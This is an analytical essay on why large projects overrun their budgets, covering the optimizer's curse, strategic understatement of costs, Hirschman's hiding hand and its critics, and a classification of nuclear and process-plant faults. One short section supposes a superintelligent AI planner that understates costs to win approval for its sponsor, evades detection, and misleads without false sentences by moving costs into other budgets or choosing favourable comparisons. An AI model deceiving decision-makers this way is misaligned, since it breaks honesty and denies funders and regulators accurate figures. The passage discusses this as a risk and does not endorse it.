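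Vilkkumaa and Liesiö measured how much selection contributed to overruns in 5,610 highway contracts in California, where the state usually hired the lowest bidder. The final payments came to $27.65 billion, 11% more than the winning bids. Selection played no part in the 131 contracts with only one bidder, so the researchers used these to estimate how far bids were too low in general. They attributed 67% of the total overrun to selection and 24% to a general bias in the bids, and could not explain the rest.

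Those shares are uncertain (the 95% confidence interval for selection is 49–82%), and contracts that attract only one bidder may be unusual. The study also concerns the choice of a contractor for ordinary roadworks that the state had already specified. A company choosing between untried processes has much less information.

### The optimizer's curse and its correction

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave the effect its usual name in decision theory. Anyone who chooses the option with the highest uncertain estimate, and takes that estimate at face value, should expect the option's true value to fall short of it. A correction to the paper (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives figures for three options. If all three are equally good, the average shortfall is 0.85 standard deviations of the estimation error. If their true values are one standard deviation apart, it falls to 0.54,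 and the decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time.

Their remedy is to combine each estimate with what the decision-maker knew beforehand, using Bayes' rule. If true costs and errors are both normally distributed, the corrected estimate is:

Corrected estimate = m + w × (estimate − m), where w = σ² / (σ² + τ²)

Here m is the average true cost of such projects, and σ and τ are the standard deviations of their true costs and of the estimation errors, respectively. The larger the errors, the closer the corrected figure is to the average. Kahneman and Tversky's procedure for adjusting a forecast towards its reference class works the same way.

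Now suppose the true costs of the five designs vary around $100 million with a standard deviation of $10 million. If the estimation errors have a standard deviation of $20 million, w is 100 / (100 + 400), or 0.2. The lowest estimate averages $74.0 million, and the formula corrects it to 100 + 0.2 × (74.0 − 100), or $94.8 million, which is what the chosen plants cost on average.

| Standard deviation of errors | Average lowest estimate | Average corrected estimate | Average actual cost |
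|---|---|---|---|
| $20m | $74.0m | $94.8m | $94.8m |
| $5m | $87.0m | $89.6m | $89.6m |
| None | $88.4m | $88.4m | $88.4m |

The correction removes an average overrun of 28% in the top row, but the company still builds the same plant at the same cost. Individual plants still miss the corrected forecast, with a standard deviation of about $9 million. To save money, the company needs more accurate estimates, which help it identify the cheaper designs. Cutting the errors from $20 million to $5 million saves $5.2 million per plant on average.

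The correction can also save money by changing which design is chosen, if some estimates are less reliable than others. For example, a proven design might be estimated at $95 million with a standard error of $5 million, and a new one at $85 million with a standard error of $30 million. With the same average and spread of true costs as before, the corrected estimates are $96.0 million and $98.5 million, so the proven design is the better choice.

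But the company needs to know m, σ and τ to use the formula. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö could calculate them fully for the California contracts only after the work was finished. As a substitute, they combined the bids with the state engineers' estimates, which used published prices from earlier jobs. Using the combined estimates would have reduced the total overrun from 11.1% to 2.3%, but there are no published prices for the parts of an untried reactor.

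One reader of the online essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* hoped a superintelligence would suffer less from the curse than a human would. Another expected the problem to be just as serious because the world is always more complex than any model of it. The formula suggests that a planner that knows the size of its errors can avoid disappointment on average, even if it can't reduce them. The size of those errors is hardest to judge for a design unlike any before it.

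### Who gains from a low figure

The discussion so far has assumed honest estimates. Strategic misrepresentation means deliberately understating a project's cost, or overstating its benefits, to get it approved. If five towns compete for one national grant and four submit honest estimates, the town that understates its cost is the most likely to win. Choosing the lowest estimate therefore favours dishonest sponsors as well as those whose honest estimates happen to be too low, and honest sponsors who keep losing have a reason to start understating their costs.

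The temptation to underestimate costs is strongest when the people who benefit don't pay. Eliasson (2024), in *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects*, followed Swedish road and rail projects from their first appearance in the national plan. Estimates rose by 28% on average between the early and late planning stages, while costs rose only 7% after the decision to start construction. This helps explain how Swedish projects can usually meet their final budgets even though early estimates are often much too low.

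The Swedish government can cancel a project at each of three decision points, but it rarely does. Once a project is in the plan, a higher estimate later is unlikely to get it cancelled, so its beneficiaries have a reason to keep the initial figure low. Landowners and municipalities whose cooperation the project needs can also demand expensive concessions.

Contractors have a similar incentive. Many road contracts pay a price per unit for each type of work, and the client compares bids using its own estimate of the quantities. Suppose the client expects 1,000 tonnes of rock and 1,000 tonnes of gravel, but a contractor can see that there will be 2,000 tonnes of rock. At a fair price of $50 a tonne for either, the contractor would bid $100,000. Instead it bids $80 for rock and $10 for gravel, a total of $90,000, and wins. The final bill is $170,000, although the same work at fair prices would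 have cost $150,000.

California can reject a bid as lopsided as that one, but Vilkkumaa and Liesiö cite evidence that contractors do adjust their prices this way. A contractor can also bid low and make up the difference through claims for extra work, because replacing the contractor halfway through the project would be expensive.

Money already spent strengthens the position of both sponsors and contractors. For example, an owner might approve a plant worth $120 million to it at an estimated cost of $100 million, then learn after spending $80 million that finishing will take another $100 million. The owner should continue, because the remaining $100 million buys a plant worth $120 million, but it will end up paying $180 million in total. A sponsor who knew the real cost from the start could get the plant built by concealing it until the owner had spent more than $60 million, because even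 an owner with perfect judgement would then finish the plant.

### Evidence that planners knew

Some planners have admitted to understating costs. In the 1980s Martin Wachs, an American planning scholar, interviewed officials, consultants and planners who had worked on public transport projects. Many told him that they had adjusted forecasts until the figures satisfied their superiors, whether or not the figures were technically justified. Flyvbjerg and the consultancy COWI interviewed British transport planners for a government study in 2004. One said that planners often know a budget is too low but find it hard to tell local politicians, who know that a high cost reduces the chance of national funding.

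These interviews show that deliberate understatement happens, but not how often. The people who agreed to talk may not be typical, and a planner whose forecast turned out badly might prefer to blame a superior. *Rethinking the Study of Cost Overruns* (Andalib and Mills, 2026) found that 66 of 108 studies it reviewed relied on people's perceptions of what causes overruns, which may differ from the real causes. It also reports that many researchers consider the case for deception weak because intent is so hard to prove.

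Oslo's opera house shows how hard it can be to tell why an estimate left out a cost. According to Andalib and Mills, the first estimate omitted a redesign of the surrounding roads, which became a separate project and eventually cost more than the opera house. The Norwegian researchers who studied the case suspected a political motive, but someone who honestly regarded the roads as a separate project could have produced the same estimate.

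Documents can be better evidence than the size of an overrun, as with the Bechtel report that V.C. Summer's owners withheld from regulators. In RAND's study, managers sent estimates back to be reduced. This is more ambiguous evidence, because a manager may sincerely believe that the estimator was too cautious.

### What better reasoning can fix

An owner who wants an accurate budget can correct for selection without anyone else's cooperation. A better reasoner would make this correction more accurately and could also make smaller errors by inferring more from the available drawings and records, but it could not remove errors that come from facts nobody has measured.

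Reducing misrepresentation requires different rules, or sponsors who prefer the truth. Adding the same percentage to every estimate doesn't change which project looks cheapest, so the sponsor who understated the most still wins. Eliasson recommends that governments investigate costs and benefits properly before making irrevocable decisions. A sponsor also has less reason to understate costs if it must pay part of any overrun, or if someone independent prepares the estimate.

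Norway has outside experts review estimates before parliament approves the budget. Eliasson cites research that found much smaller overruns after these reviews began, and Andalib and Mills report that Norwegian projects now tend to finish slightly under budget. As in Britain, part of the improvement may reflect only larger budgets.

### An AI planner working for the sponsor

A superintelligent planner could know what a plant will probably cost and still report a lower figure. Its honesty would depend on how its developers had trained it and what the sponsor asked it to do. If the sponsor wanted the application most likely to win approval, a planner that pursued only that goal would have the same reason to understate costs as a human planner, and would probably be better at avoiding detection.

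Training it never to make a false statement would not fully solve the problem. Without writing a false sentence in the application, it could still put the access roads in another budget, as in Oslo, or compare a reactor with ordinary thermal power stations because their average overrun is smaller.

A sponsor could mislead the government even with an honest planner, by asking for five estimates based on different assumptions and submitting only the lowest. If the errors were independent and as large as in the first example, the submitted estimate for a $100 million plant would average $77 million. Estimates from the same system would probably share some errors, which would make the gap smaller.

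The government could require the sponsor to submit every estimate, or it could commission one from its own AI planner. That planner would need the same site surveys and test results as the sponsor's planner, and the sponsor might be the only one who has them.

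## The hiding hand and whether underestimating difficulty helps

A low estimate can do good if an accurate one would have stopped a project that later turned out well. In *The principle of the hiding hand*, the economist Albert Hirschman (1967) argued that this happens because planners underestimate both the difficulties ahead and their own ability to overcome them. If they saw the difficulties but not this ability, they would never start. Instead, they start without knowing how hard the project will be, and once committed, they turn out to be more inventive than they expected. Hirschman named this the hiding hand, after Adam Smith's invisible hand.

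Hirschman was building on the economic historian John Sawyer, who had studied large American projects of the early nineteenth century. Some investors had badly underestimated the cost and would not have begun had they known it, but they had also underestimated demand, and the extra demand rescued their projects. Sawyer did not explain the extra demand, whereas Hirschman attributed such rescues to human problem-solving.

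### The Karnaphuli paper mill

Hirschman's main example is a pulp and paper mill on the Karnaphuli river in East Pakistan, now Bangladesh. A state corporation planned the mill to use bamboo from forests upstream, and it opened in 1953. Its managers had made good progress on the early technical problems by 1959, when a private company took over.

Soon afterwards the bamboo flowered, which it does only once every 50 to 70 years, and died. People knew that flowering killed the plant, but not that the dead stems would fall apart on the way down the river and be useless for pulp. The new shoots also needed several years to reach a usable size. In its seventh year, the mill lost the variety that had supplied about 85% of its raw material.

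The managers first imported pulp, which was expensive. They then set up an organisation to collect bamboo from villages across East Pakistan, where boats could carry it cheaply, and had other timber cut in the hills. Researchers began looking for fast-growing species to replace some of the bamboo, and got permission to plant a six-square-mile trial. Hirschman thought the mill might end up with a more varied supply than its planners had intended.

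The rescue did not last. Flyvbjerg (2018) points out in *Planning Fallacy or Hiding Hand* that Lavagnon Ika, who studies project management and mostly defends Hirschman, calls the mill "a disastrous development failure". Several of Hirschman's other successes also failed soon after he studied them.

### Hirschman's own limits

Hirschman thought the difficulties had to appear late, after the planners had committed so much money, effort and reputation that they would rather solve the problem than give up. He compared two schemes that colonial administrators in East Africa began at the same time, with similar financial trouble in their early years. The administrators abandoned the Groundnut Scheme, a farming project, after a few years. At the Owen Falls hydroelectric station in Uganda, the expected industrial customers did not arrive, so the electricity board built transmission lines and sold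 the power to Kenya and to smaller Ugandan towns. Hirschman added that the station's survival did not prove that building it had been a good decision.

He also described how promoters hide difficulties from others, for example by presenting a new scheme as a copy of a proven one. After the Second World War, they promoted river projects in countries from Brazil to Iran as copies of the Tennessee Valley Authority, an American programme of dams. Factories suit this technique because they look as if a company could build them anywhere. The chemical companies in RAND's study made a similar mistake on their own when they overestimated how much they knew from the plant next door.

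Hirschman praised the hiding hand only within limits. It mainly helps people who lack confidence in their ability to solve problems, so countries with a long record of innovation need it less. He called it a transitional mechanism and hoped the transition would be short, because people who depend on it start more projects that fail than people who can judge risks do. He also warned that underestimating costs and exaggerating benefits at the same time had often led to disaster.

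### When ignorance pays

Hirschman gave no formula, but his argument depends on three conditions:

- The true cost would have deterred the builder.
- The builder can solve the problem after committing to the project.
- The unforeseen benefit is larger than the unforeseen cost.

Suppose a company expects a mill to cost $100 million and bring in $120 million. The true cost is $150 million, and the company would not have built the mill if it had known. It builds the mill, runs into trouble and finds new customers who bring in another $60 million. The mill brings in $180 million in total, so the company gains $30 million instead of the $20 million it had planned.

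A second company makes the same estimates and has the same true cost, but it finds no new customers and loses some of those it expected. Its mill brings in $100 million, for a loss of $50 million. An accurate cost estimate would have saved it that money.

In the first example, the outcome also depends on when the company discovers the true cost. At that point, it still expects to earn only $120 million. If it has spent $20 million, it needs another $130 million to finish, so it gives up and never finds the new customers. If it has already spent $90 million, it needs only $60 million more, so it carries on.

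The project can be worthwhile without meeting the third condition. If the new customers were worth only $40 million, the mill would bring in $160 million and still make a profit, although the unforeseen benefit would be smaller than the unforeseen cost. How researchers count successes therefore depends on whether they require the third condition or only a profit.

### The test on 2,062 projects

Hirschman had studied only 11 projects. Flyvbjerg's *The Fallacy of Beneficial Ignorance* tested the principle on 2,062 projects from 104 countries, covering the years 1927 to 2013. Flyvbjerg and Sunstein's *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand* (2015) analyzed the same data more fully.

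They measured cost overruns in the Oxford group's usual way, against the budget at the decision to build. They measured benefits by dividing actual use by forecast use, normally for the first year of operation. Use meant traffic for a road or railway and electricity generated for a power plant. If benefits exceeded their forecast by a larger percentage than costs did, they counted the project as an example of Hirschman's benevolent hiding hand. They counted all the others as malevolent, meaning that planners didn't see the difficulties and nothing made up for them. They describe this as the planning fallacy extended from schedules to costs and benefits.

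The last two columns of the table cover only the 327 projects with figures for both costs and benefits. Each average uses every project with the relevant figure.

| Project type | Average cost overrun | Average benefit shortfall | Projects with both figures | Benevolent share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridges | 32% | 4% | 16 | 38% |
| Buildings | 36% | 1% | 18 | 28% |
| Power plants | 36% | 6% | 23 | 26% |
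| Roads | 24% | 4% | 126 | 25% |
| Tunnels | 36% | 19% | 14 | 21% |
| Dams | 96% | 11% | 78 | 18% |
| Rail | 40% | 34% | 48 | 17% |
| Bus rapid transit | 41% | 58% | 4 | 0% |
| All | 39% | 10% | 327 | 22% |

The benevolent version fits 22% of the projects and the malevolent version 78%. Denmark's Great Belt bridge, one of the successes, cost 45% more than planned, but its benefits were 90% above forecast.

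The 22% does not measure how often ignorance led to a good project. Under the definition used, a road that came in 10% under budget and had exactly the expected traffic would count as benevolent, although it had no hidden difficulty. A road that met both forecasts exactly would count as malevolent. A project with expected benefits of twice its cost would also count as malevolent if it went 50% over budget and delivered those benefits, although it would still be worth a third more than it cost. The researchers also did not check whether knowing the true cost would have deterred anyone.

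The averages are stronger evidence. If benefits usually grew to match unexpected costs, both would be above forecast. Among the 327 projects, costs averaged 53% above forecast and benefits averaged 11% below.

A few great successes could in principle offset the losses from many failures. Flyvbjerg tested this too and found that the malevolent projects had the larger effect. But his test compares ranks rather than sums of money, so one or two enormous successes would hardly change the result.

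Flyvbjerg also explains how Hirschman could have found a pattern that is uncommon in the larger sample. According to Hirschman's biographer, Jeremy Adelman, the managers Hirschman interviewed kept telling him that their projects had failed. Hirschman admitted privately that he had wanted to emphasise unexpected successes, but he did not tell his readers.

### The replies to Flyvbjerg

Three critics replied in 2018, and much of their criticism concerned the measure of benefits. Ika (2018), in *Beneficial or Detrimental Ignorance*, objects that Flyvbjerg defined costs and benefits too narrowly, left out unintended effects and ignored how managers solve problems. A project can go badly over budget and still achieve its purpose. Graham Room (2018), in *The Hiding Hand*, accepts that Hirschman had too little evidence, but wants to count a project's wider effects on development.

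The San Lorenzo irrigation project in Peru, one of Hirschman's examples, shows what these critics mean. Political changes and second thoughts delayed it for years. During the delay, officials turned it into a trial of small family farms for landless people, and it trained administrators who could use the lessons elsewhere. Measuring only the water delivered in the first year would miss these results.

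Flyvbjerg answers with a review by the transport economist Roger Vickerman, who found that wider benefits, where they exist, typically add 10–20% to a project's benefits. Adding 20% would raise average benefits in the 327 projects from 89% of forecast to about 107%, while costs were 153% of forecast. This is a good answer for roads and railways, but it has little bearing on a project whose main by-product is trained people or technical knowledge, which Vickerman's figures were not meant to cover.

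The critics also object that benefits were measured over too short a period. Flyvbjerg replies that projects with low benefits in the first year usually stay below forecast. More than five years after it opened, the Channel Tunnel had only 45% of the train passengers forecast for its opening year. But first-year output is a poorer guide to a new process plant, since output at the plants RAND studied rose sharply during that year. At Karnaphuli, the bamboo died in the mill's seventh year, so a first-year figure would have missed both the crisis and the response. A longer period would not always help Hirschman's case, since it would also include the mill's eventual failure.

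Lepenies (2018) argues that Flyvbjerg's method is flawed because he judged qualitative work by the standards of large statistical samples. Sunstein had made a similar point in comments on Flyvbjerg's draft, calling the hiding hand a mechanism and not a hypothesis. Flyvbjerg replies that Hirschman made a claim about frequency when he used the word "typically" in the book version.

Hirschman's wording supports the critics on this point. His sentence with "typically" says that people take on new tasks because the tasks look easier than they are. About the outcome, he wrote only that people attack the unexpected difficulties "and sometimes even succeed". But he also called the idea a general principle of action, and some readers took comfort from it. The head of the World Bank's economics department told him it had eased his worry that modern appraisal methods would have prevented much of the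 world's existing development. Flyvbjerg therefore had good reason to ask how often people overcome the difficulties, even if Hirschman never gave a number.

Ika also collected his own data on 161 World Bank projects and concluded that the hiding hand prevails. World Bank supervisors each recalled a project and rated its performance on a seven-point scale. Flyvbjerg rightly objects that people remember their own projects too favourably, and that Ika counted four of the seven ratings as success, so random answers would produce 57% successes. By Flyvbjerg's account, Ika found the planning fallacy in 3% of the projects and the hiding hand four times as often, which would be about 12%, so the hiding hand would not be typical even in these data.

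Thiel and Grabher (2023), in *Abolish, accept, apply*, discuss a proposed compromise, the "project behavior principle", which allows for both the planning fallacy and the hiding hand. It would help people judge when to trust statistics and when to trust rules of thumb or instinct. The principle is sensible but hard to test, because it does not predict whether the planning fallacy or the hiding hand will occur in a given project.

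The hiding hand can also serve as an excuse for deception. Hirschman's planners sincerely don't know how difficult a project will be, but Willie Brown, a former mayor of San Francisco, was not ignorant when he defended a transit terminal that was about $300 million over budget. In a 2013 column that Flyvbjerg quotes, Brown wrote, "If people knew the real cost from the start, nothing would ever be approved."

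### First plants and later builders

The test covers eight project types, none of them defined by new technology, and its measure of benefits leaves out what other builders learn. That knowledge may be the largest benefit of a first-of-a-kind plant. Hirschman argued that a venture with serious early trouble can deserve to rank above one with the same financial return and no trouble, because people learn from the experience.

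Let C be the true cost of the first plant and V the value of its own output. If its lessons save s on each of N later plants, the first plant is worth building for society as a whole when:

V + N × s > C

The first builder usually receives only a share of those savings, k, so building pays for that company only when:

V + k × N × s > C

Suppose the first plant costs $1.5 billion, its output is worth $1.2 billion, and the lessons from building it save $100 million on each of five later plants. The total benefit is $1.7 billion, so the plant is worth building. But the owner loses money unless it receives at least 60% of the savings. If competitors can copy the lessons for free, an owner with an accurate forecast won't build the plant, while one that wrongly expects it to cost $1 billion will. This is the best case for the hiding hand in new technology, because the owner's mistake leads it to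 pay for knowledge that other companies use.

The case depends on later plants being built. If the chance of that is 50%, the expected saving is $250 million, which does not cover the owner's loss. Delay also reduces the present value of the savings. At a discount rate of 5% a year, savings of $500 million ten years from now are worth about $307 million today.

First plants have often had few successors. POET-DSM hoped that an industry would follow its LIBERTY plant, but paused commercial production there. Countries built few breeder reactors after the first prototypes because uranium was cheap. Other companies can still learn from a failed plant that a process is not worth copying, though they may be able to learn this more cheaply from a trial of the riskiest machine.

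An underestimate can also limit what engineers learn from a plant, because an owner who did not expect the expense may close it early. Southern stopped gasification at Kemper a few months before some of the planned repairs, so nobody found out whether those repairs would have worked.

### What an accurate forecaster would approve

A forecaster who corrected only the cost estimate could do harm. In the first mill example, they would compare the true cost of $150 million with expected earnings of $120 million and advise against building. If they also corrected the benefits, they would expect earnings of $180 million and approve the mill. Hirschman's argument is therefore strongest against people who have become realistic about difficulties but are still pessimistic about solutions.

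Hirschman thought nobody could make the second correction, because creativity always comes as a surprise. But a forecaster can use past projects to estimate how often managers found a solution and what it was worth, without foreseeing the particular solution. As a hypothetical example, if the mill costs $150 million and will bring in either $180 million or $100 million, it is worth building when the chance of the better outcome is above about 63%. If the chance were 22%, the share of benevolent cases in Flyvbjerg's sample, the average loss would be about $32 million.

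Accurate forecasts also make difficulties cheaper to solve. If the planners at Karnaphuli had known that the bamboo would die, they could have planted other species years earlier and imported less pulp. A builder who underestimates the difficulties also cannot tell the first mill from the second, because both companies start with the same mistaken estimates, which lead one to a profit and the other to a loss.

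Even with an accurate forecast, the first builder might be right to refuse a plant that would benefit everyone else, because it would count only the lessons it could use or sell. Governments and later customers can change that decision by openly paying for the lessons. The US government and Ontario Power Generation could each support a first reactor without believing it would be cheap. The US government is paying part of the cost of TerraPower's reactor in Wyoming. Ontario Power Generation plans four reactors of the same design at Darlington, so it will keep many of the savings itself.

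Open payment can also fail, because voters may refuse to pay for knowledge that other countries will use, and a government may not trust a company's claim about what others will learn. An underestimate could then still get a useful plant built, but sponsors of useless plants can make the same claims about learning. A smaller first project reduces how much anyone has to take on trust. Hirschman himself advised that projects whose troubles were likely to appear early should grow gradually from a pilot, under an agency with a long-term commitment to their success.

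## Sorting the causes into cognitive, institutional and physical

An owner can use an accurate forecast to estimate roughly what a plant will cost, but preventing a particular fault requires more specific knowledge, which in some cases nobody could have had. Three questions help identify those cases.

### The three questions

1. Did the information needed to prevent the fault exist when people made the decision that led to it?
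2. If it existed, did nobody draw the conclusion, or did incentives or organisation block it?
3. If it did not exist, could a small test have supplied it, or only full-scale construction or long operation?

The second question separates cognitive faults from institutional ones. If the information did not exist, the fault is physical, and the third question is how much it would have cost the owner to obtain it.

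Information counts as existing if someone had recorded it or an engineer could have worked it out from records and accepted theory. By this standard, the evidence behind RAND's equations existed before 1981. The main barrier to using it was company secrecy, an institutional cause.

One way to tell a cognitive cause from an institutional one is to ask whether a better engineer with the same documents and authority would have prevented the fault. If not, the cause is institutional.

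How a cause is classified also depends on which decision is being examined. When builders poured concrete for the first AP1000 in 2009, nobody knew how its full-size coolant pumps would behave over many hours of operation. By early 2013 a pump blade had broken in a test, so anyone who still counted on prompt delivery was ignoring available information.

### Ten faults

| Fault | Reason for the classification | Classification | Strongest case for a different one |
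|---|---|---|---|
| Olkiluoto 3 and Flamanville 3: construction began with unfinished drawings | The companies knew the state of the drawings but had commercial reasons to start | Institutional | Cognitive: they underestimated how long detailed design would take |
| Flamanville 3: substandard steam-pipe welds | Framatome knew the requirements but did not pass them all to its subcontractor | Institutional | Cognitive: a careful reader of the subcontract could have caught the omission |
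| Flamanville 3: excess carbon in the vessel lid | Someone had to cut up a similar part to measure the carbon | Physical, small test | Cognitive: metallurgists had long understood how carbon collects in ingots |
| AP1000: faulty coolant pumps | The faults appeared when full-size pumps ran in a test loop | Physical, component test | Institutional: builders poured concrete before the tests were complete |
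| Taishan 1: damaged fuel rods | Springs broke after nearly two years of radiation, corrosion and vibration | Physical, long operation | Cognitive: EDF had seen similar wear in other reactors |
| Phénix: sudden drops in power | Engineers never established the cause | Physical, long operation | Cognitive: they had wrongly blamed similar events on control rods |
| Monju: broken temperature probe | Engineers knew about this kind of vibration from other structures | Cognitive | Institutional: the design rules for such probes did not cover it |
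| Kemper: leaking gas-cooler tubes | Calculations later showed that the tubes were too thin at their supports | Cognitive | Physical: designers may not have known the real loads |
| American cellulosic ethanol plants: jammed machinery | Companies lacked data on how full-size machines handled wet and dirty bales | Physical, component test | Institutional: several companies accepted suppliers' guarantees without adequate tests |
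| National Ignition Facility: no ignition in 2010–12 | Real shots revealed effects that the simulations had missed or underestimated | Physical, full scale | Cognitive: designers could have modelled the membrane they dismissed as unimportant |

Six of the ten faults are physical, two institutional and two cognitive. Using the alternative classification in every row would change the counts to one physical, three institutional and six cognitive. The classification of the welds is fairly secure on the main point, because the companies had written the requirement themselves. The Kemper tubes could be classified either way, depending on what the designers knew about the loads.

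A list of this kind probably includes too few institutional causes, so these counts are not estimates of how common each cause is. All ten cases are well documented, and most involve an identifiable part or process. Lost skills and slow approvals are harder to identify because they leave no failed part for an investigator to examine.

For three of the six physical faults, a test that did not require a complete plant could have supplied the missing information, and people decided whether to run it.

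### Building before testing

A physical unknown leads to an overrun when an owner commits money and a completion date before resolving it. If an owner borrows $5 billion at 5% a year to build a reactor and its pumps then need a two-year redesign, the interest over those two years is about $510 million. Testing the pumps first would not have shortened the redesign, but the owner would not yet have borrowed most of the money. The interest therefore results from the decision to start early, even though the redesign has a physical cause.

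Starting early can still be a good decision. Suppose that, compared with waiting, it gains the owner $200 million if the pumps pass and loses $500 million if they fail. Starting early is then better on average if the chance of failure is below 2/7, about 29%. An owner who had good reason to put the chance at 10% made a sensible choice even if the pumps failed. The decision was a cognitive failure if the evidence pointed to a 60% chance and nobody worked that out. It was an institutional failure if engineers reported 60% and managers went ahead to keep a political promise.

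Companies can also disagree about who should have obtained the information. At Vogtle, contractors charged an extra $58 million for excavation and claimed that the owners had given them incomplete information about the site. The owners paid half and the contractors sued for the rest (Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues, 2026, *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns*). Even if the contractors were right, the size of the bill does not show whether the cause was a survey that nobody had done, a record that nobody had read or a contract that gave nobody a reason to check.

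### Hindsight

An investigator who starts from a failure and searches the files for a warning will often find one. Suppose engineers on a large project record 2,000 concerns, and 20 of them turn out to be serious faults costing $40 million each. Every serious fault then has a documented warning, but only 1% of the concerns were serious. If each concern cost $500,000 to investigate, checking them all would cost $1 billion to prevent $800 million in damage.

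On these figures, ignoring a particular concern was a cognitive failure only if someone could have seen from the information available at the time that it was more dangerous than most. If a reviewer could have picked out 200 concerns that included 18 of the serious ones, checking all 200 would have cost $100 million and prevented $720 million in damage.

Investigators could reduce the effect of hindsight by giving independent engineers the original files for several plants, without saying which parts failed, and asking them to rank the risks. Few owners would release the files, though, and engineers might recognise a famous failure. The classifications in the table lack this safeguard, so they probably make the cognitive explanations look stronger than they were at the time.

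### Dividing the cost of nuclear plants

Eash-Gates and colleagues produced the most detailed breakdown of nuclear construction costs. They used US government figures for one standard Westinghouse plant and split its cost into 61 accounts, such as the turbine or site supervision. They then calculated each account's share of the plant's total cost increase between 1976 and 1987.

Indirect costs made up 72% of the total increase. These include engineering offices, supervisors, temporary buildings and payroll taxes, but not the materials, equipment and labour that go directly into the plant. In 1988 the government blamed new safety rules, changing designs, rework and low morale, among other things. Those causes are largely institutional, but the cost accounts can't confirm them because they don't record why the owner had to spend the money.

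To better understand the causes, the researchers modelled how the direct cost of the containment building changed from 1976 to 2017. They attributed about 30% of the increase to research and development, including design changes, and about 70% to changes on the construction site. Direct interference from safety inspections and similar work contributed roughly 30% of the total.

These shares depend on the researchers' judgement. For example, they attributed slower work after 1976 to a combination of new quality procedures, inspectors on site and poor management. The biggest contributor to the rise in cost after 1987 was a steel shell five times as thick, which Westinghouse needed for the AP1000's passive cooling. That was a deliberate design choice, so higher costs do not always mean something went wrong.

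Costs can also rise over time without causing an overrun, if estimators predict the rise. Eash-Gates and colleagues provide some evidence that estimators did not. Crews at Vogtle and V.C. Summer placed steel three to four times more slowly than industry guidelines assumed, and concrete eight to thirteen times more slowly. An older survey found craft workers unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, mainly because of missing materials and tools, crowded work areas and clashes between crews. The slow work had largely institutional causes, but anyone who used the guidelines without checking them against this record of low productivity also made a cognitive error.

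Forsyth and colleagues divided costs by company instead. They compared two versions of a 1,144-megawatt American reactor from the 1980s, one with the costs of a well-run project and one with typical costs. The typical plant took 98 months to build instead of 72 and cost $1.31 billion more in 1987 dollars, including interest. They call this difference the overrun, although neither version is an estimate made before construction. In their model, rework accounts for 48% of the overrun, low productivity for 30%, extra interest for 18% and late deliveries for 4%.

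| Party | Share of the extra cost it caused | Share it received as payment |
|---|---|---|
| Designers and managers | 41% | 38% |
| Construction subcontractors | 26% | 31% |
| Regulator | 22% | 0% |
| Equipment suppliers | 11% | 13% |
| Lenders | 0% | 18% |

An error in a drawing shows why the two columns differ. The owner pays the designers to correct it, the supplier for idle factory time, the construction crew for waiting and the lenders for a longer loan. An owner who looks only at the bills will therefore blame some companies for other companies' mistakes.

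The results are sensitive to the model's assumptions. Lowering the subcontractors' assumed skill from 1.5 to 1.0 on a two-point scale raises their share of the blame from 26% to 38%. The researchers also assume that the regulator caused all the rework due to unfinished designs, which accounts for about 17 percentage points of the regulator's 22% share. That may be fair for the 1970s and 1980s, when regulators changed the rules during construction. At Flamanville, the blame for such rework would fall mainly on the companies that started building too soon.

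### Cost growth in weapon programmes

RAND's *Sources of Weapon System Cost Growth* (2008) uses official cost reports on 35 mature American weapon programmes to divide cost growth into errors in estimation and scheduling, government decisions, financial matters and miscellaneous causes. Government decisions caused more than two-thirds of the growth, measured as a simple average. Most of these changed the quantity of weapons, the requirements or the schedule.

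This result depends on how cost growth is defined, so it may overstate how much more politics matters than bad forecasts and technical surprises. RAND's *Is Weapon System Cost Growth Increasing?* defines cost growth as the final reported cost estimate divided by the baseline estimate. Under this definition, if the government plans to buy 100 aircraft at $50 million each and then buys 130 at the same price, costs grow by 30% although every aircraft meets its estimate. The RAND study of process plants avoided this problem by adjusting for changes in capacity.

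A decision can also be a response to a technical fault. If a radar fails its tests and the government delays production by two years, the extra cost could be counted under schedule decisions even though the original cause was physical. The errors category also mixes causes, because an estimate can be wrong through poor reasoning or because nobody has yet run the hardware. The two-thirds figure is good evidence that later decisions are expensive, but it can't be used to calculate how much of the extra cost had institutional causes.

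### The dispute over root causes

Flyvbjerg and colleagues call human bias, both psychological and political, the root cause of cost overrun. In their account, planners allow too little for changes in scope, so when the scope changes, the cost exceeds the budget. They count complexity, geology and bad weather as causes but not root causes, because planners know about such problems and keep underestimating them.

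According to Forster (2018), in *Academics clash on causes of transport cost overruns*, Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui put more weight on complexity and on changes in scope and definition between a project's conception and its completion than on optimism and deception. They accept that optimism and deception influence some early cost targets, but deny that any evidence shows these are the main explanation. Andalib and Mills report that Love, Ika and Pinto have since questioned the evidence too.

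Researchers disagree about the direction of the errors. Flyvbjerg and colleagues tested whether estimates were too high about as often as too low, as they would expect from honest mistakes. They found that underestimates were far more common, an imbalance that had less than a 1 in 1,000 probability of arising by chance alone. This rules out symmetrical errors, but honest errors can also be lopsided when estimators miss items or when low estimates are selected.

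The two sides also disagree about which part of a project to examine. Andalib and Mills cite a study of 12 Norwegian projects with exceptionally high overruns, in which costs rose by about 350% on average during early planning and 45% during implementation. In one project, the upgrade of an old ski jump grew into two new hills and a large arena. Andalib and Mills conclude that bias and deception, if they apply, matter mainly in the early phase, so the root cause a researcher finds depends on the baseline used to measure the overrun.

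The ski jump fits either theory. The scope clearly changed, but local promoters may have expected this and asked for a small project first. About half of the Norwegian projects had strong local promoters, and those who received a project without paying for it often understated its costs or exaggerated its benefits.

Evidence from the US military is similarly divided. RAND's *Program Characteristics That Contribute to Cost Growth* found that six programmes with extreme cost growth were generally much larger, more complex and more challenging than four with low growth, which supports the emphasis on complexity. But *Extreme Cost Growth* (Lorell, Leonard and Doll, 2015) reports that the cost of earlier programmes strongly predicts the cost of new ones, and advises planners to be sceptical of promises of large savings from new technology. Complexity therefore does not excuse a low estimate if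 planners could have used those earlier costs.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about the meaning of "root cause". Suppose a tunnel has a budget of $100 million but costs $130 million because the rock is weak. There would have been no overrun if the planner had allowed $30 million for weak rock, or if the rock had been strong. Flyvbjerg would call the missing allowance the root cause, since it explains why the estimate was low, while his critics would give a cause closer to the weak rock, which explains why the tunnel was expensive.

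Flyvbjerg and colleagues say the real problem is underestimation, and they have the better case on that question. Planners with good records of past projects could have raised their later estimates, whatever made the first ones too low.

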